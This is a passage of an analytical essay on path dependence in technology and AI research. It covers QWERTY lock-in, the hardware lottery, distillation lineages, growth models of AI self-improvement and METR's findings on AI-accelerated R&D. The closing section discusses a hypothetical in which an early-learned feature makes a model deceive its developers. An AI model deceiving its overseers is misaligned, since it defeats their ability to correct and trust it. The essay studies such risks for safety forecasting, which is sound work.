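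Arthur concludes from the model that the winner may be the worse technology, that buyers' preferences alone are not enough to predict the winner, and that small subsidies can't reverse the result. None of this holds if adoption makes a technology less valuable, because chance events average out and small subsidies still influence buyers. If adoption doesn't change a technology's value, chance events also average out, but small subsidies have no effect. Even with increasing returns, both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption level off.

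### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous proposed example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traces it to Christopher Sholes, a printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to make its typebars jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some successful rival typewriters had no typebars to jam and used a layout that David considers more sensible. But between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these rivals began to offer QWERTY too.

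David attributes this to touch typing, which instructors developed for the QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Retraining a typist also cost more than changing a machine, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David argues that this locked the industry into the wrong keyboard. He cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, paid for itself within ten days.

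*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that Dvorak is better than QWERTY. According to Puffert, it showed that David's figures came from dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also calls QWERTY's inferiority a misconception. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing instruction helped QWERTY win. Early events may well have determined which keyboard won, even if the winner was not a bad one.

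*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a later paper by Liebowitz and Margolis, separates three claims that people often confuse. An early choice can persist and do no harm. It can persist and turn out worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known at the time. Or it can persist even though people knew of a better alternative and had a feasible way to reach it. Only the last would be an avoidable error, and persistence alone doesn't show which of the three occurred.

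They also doubt that avoidable errors last, because someone can usually profit by correcting them. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B's payoff rises three times as fast with adoption. Buyers who consider only the current payoff all choose A. If payoffs change after every ten adoptions, B's owner could win the market by paying each of the first ten adopters just over 6 and each of the next ten just over 3. This would cost about 90, while 100 adoptions of B produce a total payoff of 1,750, compared with 1,450 for A.

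This remedy requires an owner who knows how good B will become and can charge later adopters for it. A published AI architecture has no such owner, since anyone can use it for free. Foresight can also strengthen lock-in, as Arthur (1989) finds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* when adopters have rational expectations about what others will choose.

There is good evidence that an early lead is not always decisive. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format launched there in 1977 and outsold Betamax within months, mainly because the larger VHS cassettes could record for longer. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory test in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of participants staying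 with an inferior product. But buyers could easily see that VHS recorded for longer, while AI researchers often can't tell how good an alternative would become with years of further work.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) applied a similar argument to computing, using the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits existing chips and software, even though other ideas may be just as good or better. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure.

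Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the basic methods decades before they had chips that could train large networks quickly. Popular programming languages for AI, such as LISP and Prolog, also suited logical reasoning better than the matrix calculations that neural networks need. Fast training became possible when researchers began using graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for video games that perform many simple calculations at once. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind compare two systems from 2012. DistBelief used tens of thousands of conventional processor cores, while AlexNet used two GPUs. In this case, unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks for decades but did not eliminate them.

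The Transformer may have benefited from the same lottery. An LSTM has to read a training text one piece at a time, whereas a Transformer can process all the pieces at once, mostly by multiplying large matrices, which GPUs do very well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this can start a feedback loop in which an architecture that trains efficiently attracts larger experiments, better software and more investment, which make it still more attractive. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg add that companies then build chips specialized for the dominant methods. The loop resembles Arthur's model, with researchers as the buyers.

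As *The Giant Hippocampus* acknowledges, none of this shows that a better architecture lost. In the ablation study by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer needed fewer arithmetic operations than an LSTM to reach the same loss, and the gap grew with scale. Chip speed does not explain this advantage, because the number of operations does not depend on how quickly a chip performs them. More years of work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, but the study is good evidence that the Transformer did not win on convenience alone.

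The fit between Transformers and chips isn't perfect either. *Focus Session* (2026) reports that most existing AI chips are designed for older image networks and general matrix calculations, with limited built-in support for operations specific to Transformers. It also describes SwiftTron, a newer chip design that runs a whole Transformer using only integer arithmetic. Some of the fit therefore developed after the Transformer had succeeded, so its advantage on today's chips may be larger than the advantage it started with.

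### What a rival architecture has to overcome

A calculation with invented numbers shows how hardware could make a better architecture look worse. Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as a Transformer, but existing chips perform those operations at a quarter of the speed. Training then takes twice as long. If engineers could raise the speed to three quarters of the Transformer's, the new design would train 1.5 times as fast as the Transformer. A laboratory that tests the first version has a good reason to reject it, so nobody does the engineering that would have made it competitive.

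Software also makes it harder to try something different. *The Grand Illusion* (2023) tested popular machine-learning libraries on different kinds of chip and found that they can lose more than 40% of their key functions when moved to other hardware. Some functions that still worked became extremely slow. A researcher whose idea needs an unusual chip may therefore have to write basic software before testing the idea.

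Tuning also favors the established method. Prime Intellect's agents may have rejected the SOAP optimizer at first because it was poorly tuned, but that mistake was easy to correct because another trial took little compute. A new architecture may need changes to its optimizer, initial weights and data as well as tuning, and testing it at a large scale takes far more compute. Small trials may also fail to show an architecture's advantage if that advantage grows with scale.

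Existing chips strongly influence even recent proposals that rival the Transformer. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) introduces SEAD, a network whose parts interact only with their neighbors. The paper attributes the Transformer's dominance to its fit with GPUs and suggests that future chips might suit SEAD better. But SEAD trains as an ordinary image network so that today's GPUs can run it efficiently. Its reported training speed also requires the correct result for every intermediate step, which ordinary text does not provide.

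*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) proposes an architecture that is less tied to current systems. It argues that Transformers mix knowledge and reasoning in the same weights, so nearly all of the weights have to be in a GPU's expensive memory when the model runs. Mobius separates the two, which could allow developers to keep most of the knowledge on cheaper drives and load it when needed. The paper acknowledges that this still requires substantial work on hardware and software. Tests on current systems may therefore understate Mobius's potential, but supporters of a mediocre architecture could make the same argument.

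Many people who make the hardware argument are promoting an alternative. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), for example, argues that researchers inevitably fit algorithms to chips, and advocates new chips that make more direct use of the physics of their circuits. Having a stake in an alternative doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for measurements that separate the effects of chip speed, software and tuning from those of the architecture itself.

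Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the opposite view, which they associate with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". On this view, methods that make the best use of growing compute eventually win, and neural networks won because they delivered results. If everyone uses similar chips, improvements to those chips help everyone, and ideas compete on more equal terms. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg worry that only ideas that suit those chips would compete equally. They recommend making the chips more general so that new ideas can get a fair test.

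Lock-in does less harm if the dominant design can absorb its rivals' best ideas. In Sengupta's experiments, for example, some of the largest gains came from replacing part of a model's standard attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. Arthur likewise noted that competing technologies come in many variants and keep changing. Today's Transformers differ considerably from the original, so the design has changed more than its unchanged name suggests. Ideas that need a different kind of chip are harder to absorb, and the hardware lottery is most likely to have excluded those.

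### Descent through weights and data

Later models can also depend on earlier ones more directly. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, while distillation trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did both when it fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. Each resulting model got its starting weights from one model and much of its reasoning style from another.

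Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the traits a student model acquires depend on both its starting weights and the teacher model that generated its training data, because students usually acquired more from a teacher built on the same base model. A widely used base model could therefore influence many later systems both by supplying their starting weights and by affecting what they can learn from related models' data.

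One model can descend from another without its developer intending it. Chatbots now write a good deal of the text on the internet, and developers collect that text to train new models. A laboratory that never deliberately distills a competitor's model may still train on that model's answers. Developers can filter out some chatbot-written text, but they can't reliably identify all of it.

Shared descent does not necessarily mean lock-in. A developer can move a fine-tuning dataset to a new base model in days, whereas an office that changed keyboards had to retrain its typists. Later training can also remove inherited behavior. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, it removed much of the protection that early safety text had provided. Inherited behavior is likely to last longest where developers reuse old outputs without checking them and later training does not counteract what models learn from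 those outputs.

### Similar capabilities within months

The case for convergence is also strong, at least for overall capability. Leading laboratories often release models with similar capabilities within months of each other, and those that fell behind have often caught up. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have usually trailed the best closed models by months rather than years. If small early accidents put laboratories on permanently different paths, we would expect larger and longer-lasting gaps.

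But this pattern only superficially resembles the similar fitness of Lenski's bacteria. Lenski kept the twelve populations apart, so their similar results showed that separate histories could produce similar outcomes. AI laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, train on much of the same internet text, buy similar chips and compete on the same benchmarks. A laboratory that catches up with another may have found its own method or copied the leader's.

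A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n results each have a correlation of ρ with every other, averaging them reduces uncertainty as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Ten laboratories with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation between laboratories, but even a moderate value would make ten similar models far less informative than they look.

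Similarities that don't affect performance are better evidence of copying. Arthur gives the example of a clock made for Florence's cathedral in 1433, whose hands turn counterclockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550. Either direction tells the time equally well, so clockmakers must have settled on one by following each other. Similarly, two language models that give the same odd wrong answer to an obscure question probably share data or ancestry, whereas they could have learned the right answer separately.

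Copying still makes the field less path-dependent when gains depend on discovery, because a laboratory that missed a useful upgrade can learn about it from a paper or a new employee. But copying can also spread mistakes. Laboratories that followed the flawed scaling advice of Kaplan and colleagues, for example, would have looked alike because they were making the same error.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

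Convergence might also happen inside the models. Minyoung Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, presents the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that AI systems represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Photographs and text both come from the same world, so a vision model and a language model could learn the same relationships between things. Huh argues that a model with more tasks to perform has fewer suitable representations to choose from, that larger models are better at finding them, and that deep networks tend to learn simple ones.

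In one experiment to test this preference for simplicity, Huh trained networks of different depths on linear problems whose answers depended on between 1 and 64 independent combinations of the inputs. Shallow networks fitted all the problems, but deeper networks did worse, especially when there were many combinations. Poor training settings could have caused this, although Huh tried a wide range of settings. The result supports a preference for simple solutions, but it does not show that two networks with this preference would reach the same one.

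To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers can use a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten whose captions the language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of pictures that appear on both lists. With 1,000 pictures, chance would give about 0.01. In the original experiments, scores rose as language models improved, but only to about 0.16. That is well above chance, but most of the pictures on the two lists still differed.

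Other measures of similarity, such as the centered kernel alignment (CKA) that Mutlu used to compare twin networks, can rise just because networks get bigger. If two layers of p units each produce unrelated random activity on n images, their expected CKA is about p/(p + n). With 1,000 images, this is 0.09 for layers of 100 units but 0.80 for layers of 4,000. Real activity is less random, and researchers can correct for the effect, but an uncorrected increase in CKA with model size is weak evidence of convergence. The nearest-neighbor score largely avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on the number of units.

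Shared data is harder to rule out as an explanation for similar representations. Two language models that learned from the same web pages might represent the world similarly because of those pages. Agreement between a language model and a vision model that never saw any text is more convincing. But people chose which photographs to take and upload, and often which categories to sort them into, so both models still learned from data that people had selected and described. A stronger test would use data that different groups had collected for different purposes.

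Mutlu's results seem to conflict with the Platonic hypothesis, because twin networks with reversed histories still differed internally after 50,000 updates on the same data. But those networks were tiny, and the hypothesis concerns what happens as models become more capable. Both could be right if training on broad data gradually removes differences that persist in small networks with a narrow task.

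Even a perfect alignment score would not rule out path dependence. The two-weight networks from earlier, (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), give the same outputs but learn at speeds that differ eightfold. The second network's hidden activity is always four times the first's, but uniform scaling doesn't change nearest neighbors or CKA, so the networks would score as perfectly aligned on both measures. Similar representations are therefore much weaker evidence of how models will respond to the next upgrade than of what they have learned so far.

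### A history that ran only once

Railway historians can compare several outcomes of the same process. Puffert describes how the engineer George Stephenson used the track width of the coal tramways he knew, which is now the width of more than half of the world's railway routes. Other regions started with different widths. In each region, new lines usually matched their neighbors, so the initial width persisted. AI research has no such separate regions. Its ideas spread around the world within days, and nearly every large laboratory adopted the Transformer.

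Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened with different hardware. The closest available test would be to tune an abandoned architecture as much as the Transformer has been tuned, then compare the two by both arithmetic operations and training time. If the abandoned architecture won, researchers would know that the field had overlooked something valuable, but a loss would be less clear because the test would still use chips, software and training methods that developers have spent years adapting to the Transformer.

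## Predicting self-improvement when upgrades are not independent

Forecasters have only one history of AI research to extrapolate from. Most summarize all of AI software as a single number and ask how fast it will grow once AI systems do the research.

### The growth equation

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual model, which comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI work. A grows at the rate

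dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labor is L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs them. Substituting this gives

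dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With compute fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which makes 1 the threshold. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.)

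Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. Each doubling of A then takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into about 46 months. The curve is meant to fit only for a while, until some limit that the model leaves out takes over, so using it doesn't require believing that A becomes infinite. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

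One such limit is the generation time, the time an AI system takes to produce its successor. If a generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Developers need weeks or months to pretrain a large model, but an agent can edit its scaffold in minutes. Pressure for shorter generations would therefore favor modifying systems in place, which is where the order of changes can matter.

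The equation represents a project's past only through A, so it predicts the same future for any two projects with the same A and the same compute, regardless of which upgrades they installed or in what order. Using β involves a similar assumption, that the difficulty of the next idea depends on how good the software is and not on which ideas are already in it.

This assumption makes r easy to estimate. When A grows at a steady rate, L^λ A^(−β) must stay constant, so A doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. A forecaster can therefore estimate r by dividing the number of doublings in software efficiency by the number of doublings in research effort over the same period. The estimate is useful for predicting future growth only if future doublings resemble past ones.

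### Ten upgrades of 1.5×

Suppose an AI system finds ten upgrades, each of which, tested alone, makes training 1.5 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the ten together give 1.5¹⁰, or about 58×. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, combined changes produced 67% of the predicted log gain in one comparison and 23% in another. At those rates, the ten upgrades would give about 15× or 2.5×.

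These ratios come from tiny models, the lower one depends on a doubtful extrapolation, and neither is a forecast for a leading system. The example shows only how much a forecast made by multiplying gains depends on assuming the gains are independent.

Interactions between upgrades can also move r across the threshold. Suppose a forecaster multiplies separately measured gains and gets an r of 1.5. If only two thirds of the log gain survives when the upgrades are combined, doubling the research effort produces one doubling of A instead of 1.5, so the true r is 1 and growth no longer accelerates. If only 23% survives, r is about 0.35.

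This correction doesn't apply to an r estimated from the field's total progress, because that total already includes the interactions between upgrades that ran together. Applying a discount would count the overlap twice. The estimate could still be wrong if future upgrades interact differently. Human researchers have mostly tested new ideas on the best system available at the time. Thousands of AI agents testing ideas on the same baseline at once might produce more overlap, since many of them could find different fixes for the same weakness.

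### Equal scores, different futures

Two hypothetical projects have the same scores, compute and growth today. Both have a λ of 0.6, but the first has a β of 0.4 and the second a β of 0.75, perhaps because its earlier upgrades left code that is harder to change. This makes r 1.5 for the first project and 0.8 for the second. If the first doubling takes six months for both, the first project becomes 32 times as efficient after 23 months and the second after 37 months.

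Their current scores and growth rates would not reveal the difference. A forecaster could repair the model by adding a second variable for how easily each system can be improved, but that variable is hard to measure before the improvements happen. Clade metaproductivity is an attempt to do so for coding agents.

The gap matters less if projects copy each other. If the second project adopts the first one's methods after two doublings, it is only about six weeks behind and stays that far behind. A forecast for the whole field could ignore such a delay. But when r is above 1, the same delay produces a growing difference in capability. On the first project's curve, a one-month lead makes a project about 12% more efficient at the start and about 25% more efficient after five doublings.

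### When an edit changes which edits are possible

The growth equation assumes that ideas get harder to find at a smooth rate. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* asks instead whether the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. Let V be the quality of the agent's work and B the highest quality that any reachable version could have. If round t of revision raises quality by η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀,

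where V₀ is the starting quality. Infinitely many positive gains can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero, so progress saturates. But if edits keep enlarging the reachable set enough for every round to gain at least some fixed amount, no ceiling can hold. The paper calls this pair of results the Stationarity Dichotomy.

Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, its ceiling is 80%, and each round closes half of the remaining gap. The first three gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and a forecaster would reasonably expect 1.25 next. But if the third edit also creates a tool that raises the ceiling to 90%, the next gain is 6.25 points. In the paper's example of such an edit, the agent writes a script that isolates its tests and can then check patches that it couldn't check before, although the language model hasn't changed.

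Enlarging the set is necessary to escape saturation but not sufficient, because each enlargement may add less than the last. The paper also assumes that the language model's weights impose a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Under that assumption, the improvement of an agent with fixed weights must eventually level off, but it could speed up several times before then.

The evidence so far doesn't show which case applies. In the paper's experiments on 55 software tasks, the gain from each extra round of revision shrank toward zero. The amount of code changed per commit also fell steadily in 401 real sessions with AI tools. But it fell the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the decline may be unrelated to a fixed set of edits. A percentage score is also a poor test of the theory because it can't exceed 100%, even if the agent keeps improving at everything else, while the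 compute-equivalent gain has no built-in maximum.

The same paper raises a problem for the substitution L = C × A, which counts more copies of an AI system as more labor. Its tests used 30 agents from one model family. Every round included at least one task that all 30 failed, and over half failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. Copies with a shared history can share weaknesses, so λ might be lower for them than for a varied group of researchers. The tests did not include agents from different developers, which might fail on different tasks.

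### Deeper achievements and faster improvement

A system can build on its own past work without getting any faster at improving. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) distinguishes the two by counting the work each achievement takes.

In one of Sunehag's examples, a program reads a string of zeros and ones that grows by one digit at a time, and after each digit it reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the program starts from scratch each time, it takes n + 1 steps for a string of n digits. If it keeps its last answer and its place in the string, each new digit takes two steps. Over 100 digits, that is 200 steps instead of 5,150.

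Sunehag calls this cumulative deepening. Each result would take more work than the last if the program had to start from its original starting point. Because the program builds on what it has kept, the next result always takes two steps, so the program never gets faster. A lineage of coding agents with steadily rising scores could be doing the same.

Sunehag's definition of recursive self-improvement also requires that, at every step, each system helps to build the next one and the next one is better at improving. It must achieve a gain of similar size for less work, or a bigger gain for the same work. The definition compares each successor with the system that produced it, because reaching a fixed score may get easier while improving beyond it gets harder. Sunehag also notes that the savings from inherited parts "do not always add up", which is another example of the interaction problem.

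The rate at which improvements arrive doesn't measure either kind of progress. If a company uses ten times as many machines and each improvement takes five times as much computation, improvements arrive twice as fast even though the system has become worse at producing them. In the growth equation, the rise in C would obscure an r below 1.

### Algorithms that need more compute

In a software intelligence explosion, AI-made software improvements accelerate AI progress while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Past progress is an imperfect guide to this because forecasters estimate r from a period when compute was growing, and some algorithms help more as compute grows.

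Forethought uses projections from Gundlach and colleagues to compare algorithmic progress with and without growth in compute. With the historical growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of about 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose by a factor of only 155, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155× gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be much longer than 13 months.

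The simplest conclusion is that a software explosion is less likely. About half of the doublings disappear at fixed compute, so an r of 1.5 calculated from the historical total would become about 0.76 for the same research effort, below the threshold. (This assumes that the research effort was all aimed at improvements that work at fixed compute, which it wasn't.)

Forethought argues that the same facts could support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute unlocks its own pool of algorithms, past pools are little evidence about the next one. If an explosion began after training runs had grown from 10²⁷ to 10³² operations, there might be many algorithms to discover that don't work at today's scale. The estimate for 10¹⁸ operations then couldn't be used to predict what is possible at 10³².

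The first argument has more support for the near future because it extrapolates from measured gains. The second mainly widens the range of possible outcomes. It also requires compute to grow first, so it is less relevant to an explosion on today's hardware. Neither argument settles the question for post-training, where nobody has measured how gains change with scale.

Scale-dependent algorithms may also make the field less dependent on who discovers what. According to Forethought, an algorithm whose advantage grows with compute becomes easier to notice as experiments get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. A team that missed it at a small scale would have been very likely to find it at a large one. This argument doesn't apply to algorithms whose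 gains stay constant or shrink with scale.

### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

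The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

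On benchmarks, Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before, according to a METR report quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Forecasters quickly put this figure into the growth model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backward from a doubling of overall progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute hasn't sped up, algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must have increased by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about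 12 times.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson concludes that the first stage is much stronger than expected. The second stage could still weaken if experiments run short of compute, or if new algorithms depend on larger training runs. He therefore updates strongly toward early automation of AI research, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterward.

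How much credit AI deserves for the acceleration is also disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also takes compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labor then makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both makes it ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This accounting is the relevant one for a forecast with fixed hardware, because the extra compute would not be available, although someone could still argue that AI deserves credit for compute that was worth buying only because of AI.

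### What years of progress leave out

A figure in years measures how far a score has moved but not the path it took. The commenter dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a jump with no other change, but that the unreleased models rule this out. If growth is steady at 1.9 times the old rate, the next two years will bring 3.8 years of progress at the old rate. If part of the recent rise was a jump that won't happen again, they will bring about 3.3. Both estimates would be too low if the acceleration compounds.

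The figure also depends on which tasks the index includes. Epoch's index and Anthropic's version differ on how fast recent progress has been. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on difficult mathematics. A model could therefore be two years ahead on one index and one year ahead on the other. The growth equation has only one A, so a forecaster has to choose an index, and Todd considers the coding tasks more relevant to a feedback loop.

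Progress on work that is hard to grade may follow a different trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success against data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios show that a year of progress on benchmarks may amount to much less than a year of progress on work inside a company. The benchmarks may still be accurate about what they measure, since company tasks differ from benchmark tasks in many ways. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

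METR's public figures don't show how a model will respond to the next upgrade, which is their most important omission for path dependence. They don't show whether each generation of Claude makes a comparable improvement with less work than the one before it, which is Sunehag's test, or whether another laboratory at the same score would have the same prospects.

### Why the total may stay predictable

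A forecaster could accept all of this and still trust the trend, because if AI progress is the sum of many small upgrades, surprises about individual upgrades may cancel out. Similarly, the pressure of a gas is easy to predict even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

Suppose 100 upgrades each add 0.1 doublings of efficiency on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If their deviations from that average are independent, the total averages 10 doublings with a standard deviation of only 1. A forecast of the total can be close even when the forecasts for nearly every upgrade are wrong, because the errors mostly cancel.

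Much of the evidence favors this view. Lenski's bacteria reached similar fitness by different genetic routes, language models trained with different seeds had similar average accuracy, and three runs of the ELITE coding agent finished within one task of each other. The growth equation requires only that interactions and order effects average out as they did before, not that upgrades be independent.

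However, the surprises cancel this well only if they are unrelated. If the gains from every pair of the 100 upgrades have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total rises from 1 doubling to about 4.6. Path dependence can produce such a correlation, since a flaw in an early version can reduce the gain from every later upgrade. Laboratories reduce this risk for the field as a whole when they copy from each other, but a single lineage of self-modifying agents lacks this protection.

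Feedback weakens the argument further, because an early lead in capability grows when r is above 1, whereas a disturbance in a gas dies away. METR's result is also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating trends, since a forecaster who extended Anthropic's earlier trend line in October 2025 would have predicted about half of the progress that followed.

The reply is therefore strongest for totals that average over many upgrades and teams, and weakest for one system's future or for behavior that doesn't raise any score.

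### Trends and replayed histories

Some quantities suit a trend line. Others call for a spread, which researchers can estimate with replays from several saved states.

| Quantity | Forecast it as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a known training recipe at a larger scale | A trend | Scaling curves are smooth and repeated runs agree |
| Best score in the whole field | A trend whose slope can change | Many upgrades average out and laboratories copy each other |
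| Software efficiency with fixed compute | A separate trend for each level of compute | The gains from some algorithms depend on scale |
| Later versions of one self-improving agent | A spread over replays | One lineage can inherit the same fault many times |
| Behavior that training neither rewards nor penalizes | A spread over different histories | Models with similar scores can diverge under the same training |
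| When a particular team finds a particular algorithm | A spread over replays | Earlier choices affect what the team tests |

Leading laboratories could replay only the stages that take less compute, such as post-training and scaffold edits. They should treat the result as a minimum, since differences from pretraining would add to it.

The most direct way to test whether the single-number model is good enough is to predict new results for many AI systems from their current scores alone, and then again with their histories added. If the histories don't improve the predictions, forecasters can ignore them for that purpose.

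Experiments at fixed compute would test the argument about scale. If a laboratory keeps its largest training run at the same size for two years and efficiency still doubles every seven months, new algorithms don't depend much on growing compute. A doubling time of 13 months or more would suggest that they do.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes keeping the language model fixed and adding scaffold capabilities one at a time to test whether edits enlarge the set of reachable edits. After each addition, researchers would measure the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If both jump after a new tool, a smooth curve of diminishing returns is the wrong model for that agent.

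The simplest test for recursive gain is to give successive models the same budget and ask each to improve itself by a comparable amount. If each generation needs less work than the last, the self-improvement loop is getting stronger. If each needs more work but progress still speeds up, the acceleration comes from adding machines and would fade once the number of machines stopped growing.

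## Steering self-improvement when history matters

Developers of a self-improving system need to know whether a correction they make today will still be there ten versions later. If it will, early safety work stays useful for a long time, but early mistakes last just as long.

### What makes early corrections last

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) examines this problem for single training runs. It defines path dependence more narrowly, as sensitivity to the details of training, and divides it into eight questions. Several concern circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations.

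| Question | Answer that points to high path dependence |
|---|---|
| Do runs with different random seeds produce different models? | Yes, in behavior or internal workings |
| Do small changes to the training setup matter? | Yes, even between laboratories using the same broad approach |
| Do the models fall into distinct clusters? | Yes, with few models in between |
| Are the clusters stable? | Yes, so a small nudge fades and a large one moves the model for good |
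| Does a half-trained model predict the finished one? | Yes |
| Do early interventions affect the finished model? | Yes |
| Do early circuits survive? | Yes, and later learning builds on them |
| Can a simple rule predict the solution without following the training? | No, the order of learning matters |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties tend to occur together, but they offer no proof.

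In one hypothetical case, a model can learn features A and B in either order and end up the same. In another, A makes it easier to learn C, B makes it easier to learn D, and C and D exclude each other. If C makes the model accept correction and D makes it deceive its developers, detecting either one late in training shows how the model will turn out. But in a third case, a later feature, E, destroys both C and D, so a safety property that looked stable disappears near the end of training.

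High path dependence makes early tests more informative and early corrections more durable. But laboratories may get different results from slightly different versions of the same training recipe, so they have to copy a safe recipe exactly. With low path dependence, one laboratory's results apply to others, but early tests reveal little about the finished model. Hebbar and Hubinger add that inexact copying would be less dangerous if it damaged capability as well as safety, presumably because developers would notice.

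They leave open whether this trade-off is real. Consistency over time and consistency between runs could vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | Other runs are a good guide | Other runs are a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests are a good guide | Test one run early | Test every run early |
| Early tests are a poor guide | Test one finished model | Test every finished model |

How much training history matters may depend on the property. Induction heads form at about the same time in runs with different seeds, so their timing in one run is a good predictor of their timing in another. Refusal of harmful requests seems much less predictable, since it depended heavily on training history in experiments by Lu and colleagues.

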